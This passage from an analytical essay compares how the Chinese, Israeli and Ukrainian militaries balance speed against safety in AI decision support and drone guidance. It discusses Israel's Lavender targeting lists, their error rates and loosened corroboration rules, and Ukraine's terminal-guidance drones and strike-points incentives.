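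In Probasco and colleagues' account, safety and trustworthiness are not among the main themes of the PLA's requests. This is weak evidence of neglect, because they didn't count the requests by type and left out most of those for robots and autonomous vehicles, where the need for safety trials is most obvious. A purchase of testing software is also weak evidence of concern for safety, since the PLA might ignore the results.

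There were 1,039 contract notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20 percent. A change in the share of notices for testing would be good evidence of priorities, but the study doesn't give that share for either year.

### Chinese doubts about AI and Chinese officers

Chinese military writers worry about unreliable AI too. Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), an earlier Georgetown study, reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles about AI and war. Many of their authors doubted that the technology was ready, citing poor data, vulnerable networks and the difficulty of trusting a system that can't explain its output. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little recent combat data for training or testing its models. Journal authors don't decide what the PLA fields, but their articles show that engineers and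 officers can discuss the problem openly.

According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA hopes that decision-support software will make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, whose judgement it doesn't fully trust. American and British rules rely on an officer to catch the software's mistakes, but that safeguard is much weaker if the army bought the software because it expected its officers to make mistakes.

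Another of the PLA's criteria, control by the Communist Party it serves, is itself a constraint. A swarm of drones that attacked without orders would violate it even if every drone hit an enemy warship. Chinese leaders therefore have their own reasons to want AI that obeys commands and that they can switch off. Consistent with this concern, Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

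Party control does not protect civilians if the party orders the strike, and it might conflict with other safeguards. An officer who thinks the software has mistaken a ferry for a landing ship may hesitate to say so if his superiors trust the software more than they trust him. An army can also spend heavily on control without making its weapons less likely to hit the wrong target. Some of the requests, for example, were for tools that would score the risk of individuals, possibly including the PLA's own staff, from their phones and internet use.

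### Lavender in Gaza

Israel has used decision-support software in the war in Gaza, and the main evidence comes from some of the people who used it. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication. They said a system called Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They also said that at one point early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

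Lavender scored people on features they shared with known militants, such as membership of the same messaging group. Somebody then had to decide how high a score made a person a suspect. A lower threshold produces more names and more mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 people score above 90 and 950 of them are militants, while another 1,000 score between 80 and 90 and only 700 of those are. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 would double the list but raise the number of wrong names from 50 to 350, without any change to the software. One of Abraham's sources said that the number of targets depended on where the army set the threshold.

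According to the sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 percent were correct. The army then approved the list for wide use about two weeks into the war. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The army didn't attack everyone on the list, so this isn't an estimate of how many people it attacked by mistake.

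One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and that the main check was whether the person was a man. At that rate, officers could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Checking a person's sex would catch some mistakes, because the armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks, but it would miss others, such as a male teacher flagged because he had the same name as a commander.

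The sample shows that the army measured Lavender's accuracy and apparently accepted one mistake in ten in a list of people it might kill. The sources also said that officers could approve strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with a junior militant, and more than 100 along with some senior commanders. People set those limits, and a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have changed them.

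### The military's denial and later reports

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one. It described the software as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the conditions in international law and the military's own rules. The two accounts overlap, since a database that ranks people could still produce the lists that the officers described. The accounts differ mainly on how carefully people checked the names.

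Later reports have supported parts of the officers' account. The Guardian found a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence colonel described using machine learning to find new suspects in Gaza during the fighting of May 2021, which is hard to reconcile with the denial, though he also said that people made the decisions. In December 2024 the Washington Post reported, from its own sources, that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction but needed only one from the start of the war. The New York Times reported the same month that an order of 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike.

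No published record appears to confirm the 10 percent error rate or the 20-second reviews, and the six officers may have described the worst practice they saw. The change in the corroboration rule is better evidence of priorities than either figure. Before the war, the army apparently thought a prediction needed two independent sources of support. When it wanted many more targets, it required only one, though the software had not suddenly become more accurate. If the Post's sources are right, the army put capability ahead of a safeguard it had thought necessary.

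### Drones that finish without a pilot

Ukraine's main problem has been getting its drones to their targets. Watling and Reynolds (2025), of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones fail to reach them. Pilots fly these drones by watching live video, so they lose the drone if Russian jamming cuts the radio link. They can also lose the signal when the drone drops behind a hill or a building in the last few seconds of flight.

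This created demand for guidance that works without the link. In the most common version, the pilot finds a vehicle on his screen and marks it. Software on the drone then tracks the vehicle from frame to frame and steers the drone into it, even if the pilot loses the video feed and control. The pilot still selects the target, so Directive 3000.09 would count the drone as semi-autonomous, and even Senator Schiff's bill would allow it.

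If the figures Steckler cites are right, a unit that needed 50 to 100 drones to get ten to their targets now needs only 13 or 14. Drones with better guidance are then both more capable and more reliable, and Ukraine has more reason than most countries to treat reliability as essential. Better guidance may also make drones safer, since one that stays on course for a tank is less likely to crash into a house.

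The figures give little information about hits on wrong targets. If a unit recorded only whether its drones reached a target, it would count a hit on the wrong truck as a success. Tracking software can lose a vehicle behind smoke and lock onto a similar shape beside it, and a pilot with no link to the drone can't correct the mistake. There seems to be no public count of how often this happens.

### Approval at the front

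Ukraine's defence ministry approves drones for general military use after tests, then gives each model a code so the armed forces can buy and supply it. The government made this process much faster after the full-scale invasion. Brave1, a state body founded in 2023, gives grants to developers and connects them with test ranges and combat units. Volunteers and charities also give drones directly to soldiers, so equipment can reach the front without passing through a large central programme.

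Combat then serves as the main test. A unit can tell a manufacturer within days that a new Russian jammer has defeated the manufacturer's software. Hegseth wanted this kind of quick feedback in his January memo, and it should work better with these drones than with targeting software like Lavender, because the pilot often sees the drone miss. It works less well for civilian harm, because the video can cut out just before the explosion. A second drone then has to film the result, and a unit under attack may not have one to spare.

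Ukraine also rewards measured results. Units submit video of their strikes to earn points, which they can exchange for more drones and other equipment. This clearly encourages them to hit more, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that they will neglect anything that earns no points. But the video requirement is some safeguard, because units have to show what they hit. By late 2025 units could reportedly earn far more points for capturing a Russian soldier with a drone's help than for killing one, so a points system can also reward restraint when commanders want prisoners to exchange.

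Ukraine's approval process is clearly built for speed, but it may not sacrifice safety to the same degree, because a long trial would leave soldiers with older drones that mostly fail. Its weakness is that it has no published limit on mistakes, so outsiders can't tell what would make the ministry withdraw a drone that usually hits a target but sometimes hits the wrong one.

### Peace, war and the threat

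Most of the evidence about Britain, which is at peace, concerns what officials have promised to do, while most of the evidence about Ukraine, which is fighting for its survival, concerns what its drones do. A simple comparison would therefore make Britain look more careful even if the two countries had identical attitudes. British officials can wait for better evidence with little immediate risk, whereas a Ukrainian commander who waits may lose a position the same day.

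Comparing one force before and after a threat changes is more useful. Israel is the clearest case, because its army reportedly loosened both its rule on corroboration and its limit on civilian deaths at the start of the war. The army's written principles can't explain the change, because the law of war stayed the same and the army still said it followed that law. The attack of 7 October 2023 can explain it, though fear was probably not the only reason, since anger and political pressure could have had the same effect.

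Threat doesn't explain everything, though. Ukraine faces a greater danger to its existence than Israel did, yet a person still chooses the target for most of its guided drones. This may reflect the limits of the software more than any principle, and the practice could change once a cheap drone can reliably recognise a tank by itself. The United States faced no comparable danger at home in its campaign against Iran but still used AI to propose targets very quickly. China is at peace yet sets deadlines of a few months, which fits the models in which rivalry alone makes states hurry.

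As with older weapons, it also matters who suffers from a mistake. Ukrainian soldiers whose drone loses its way can complain to the manufacturer, but a man whom Lavender listed by mistake could not report the error to the people who set the threshold. A severe threat gives an army strong reasons to correct mistakes that harm its own soldiers and to tolerate those that harm people wrongly listed as targets.

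Written principles can still matter if they give someone the power to refuse under pressure. JSP 936 does this on paper with its duty to halt a harmful system, but in a war a commander would have a strong argument for using the freedom to adapt the rules.
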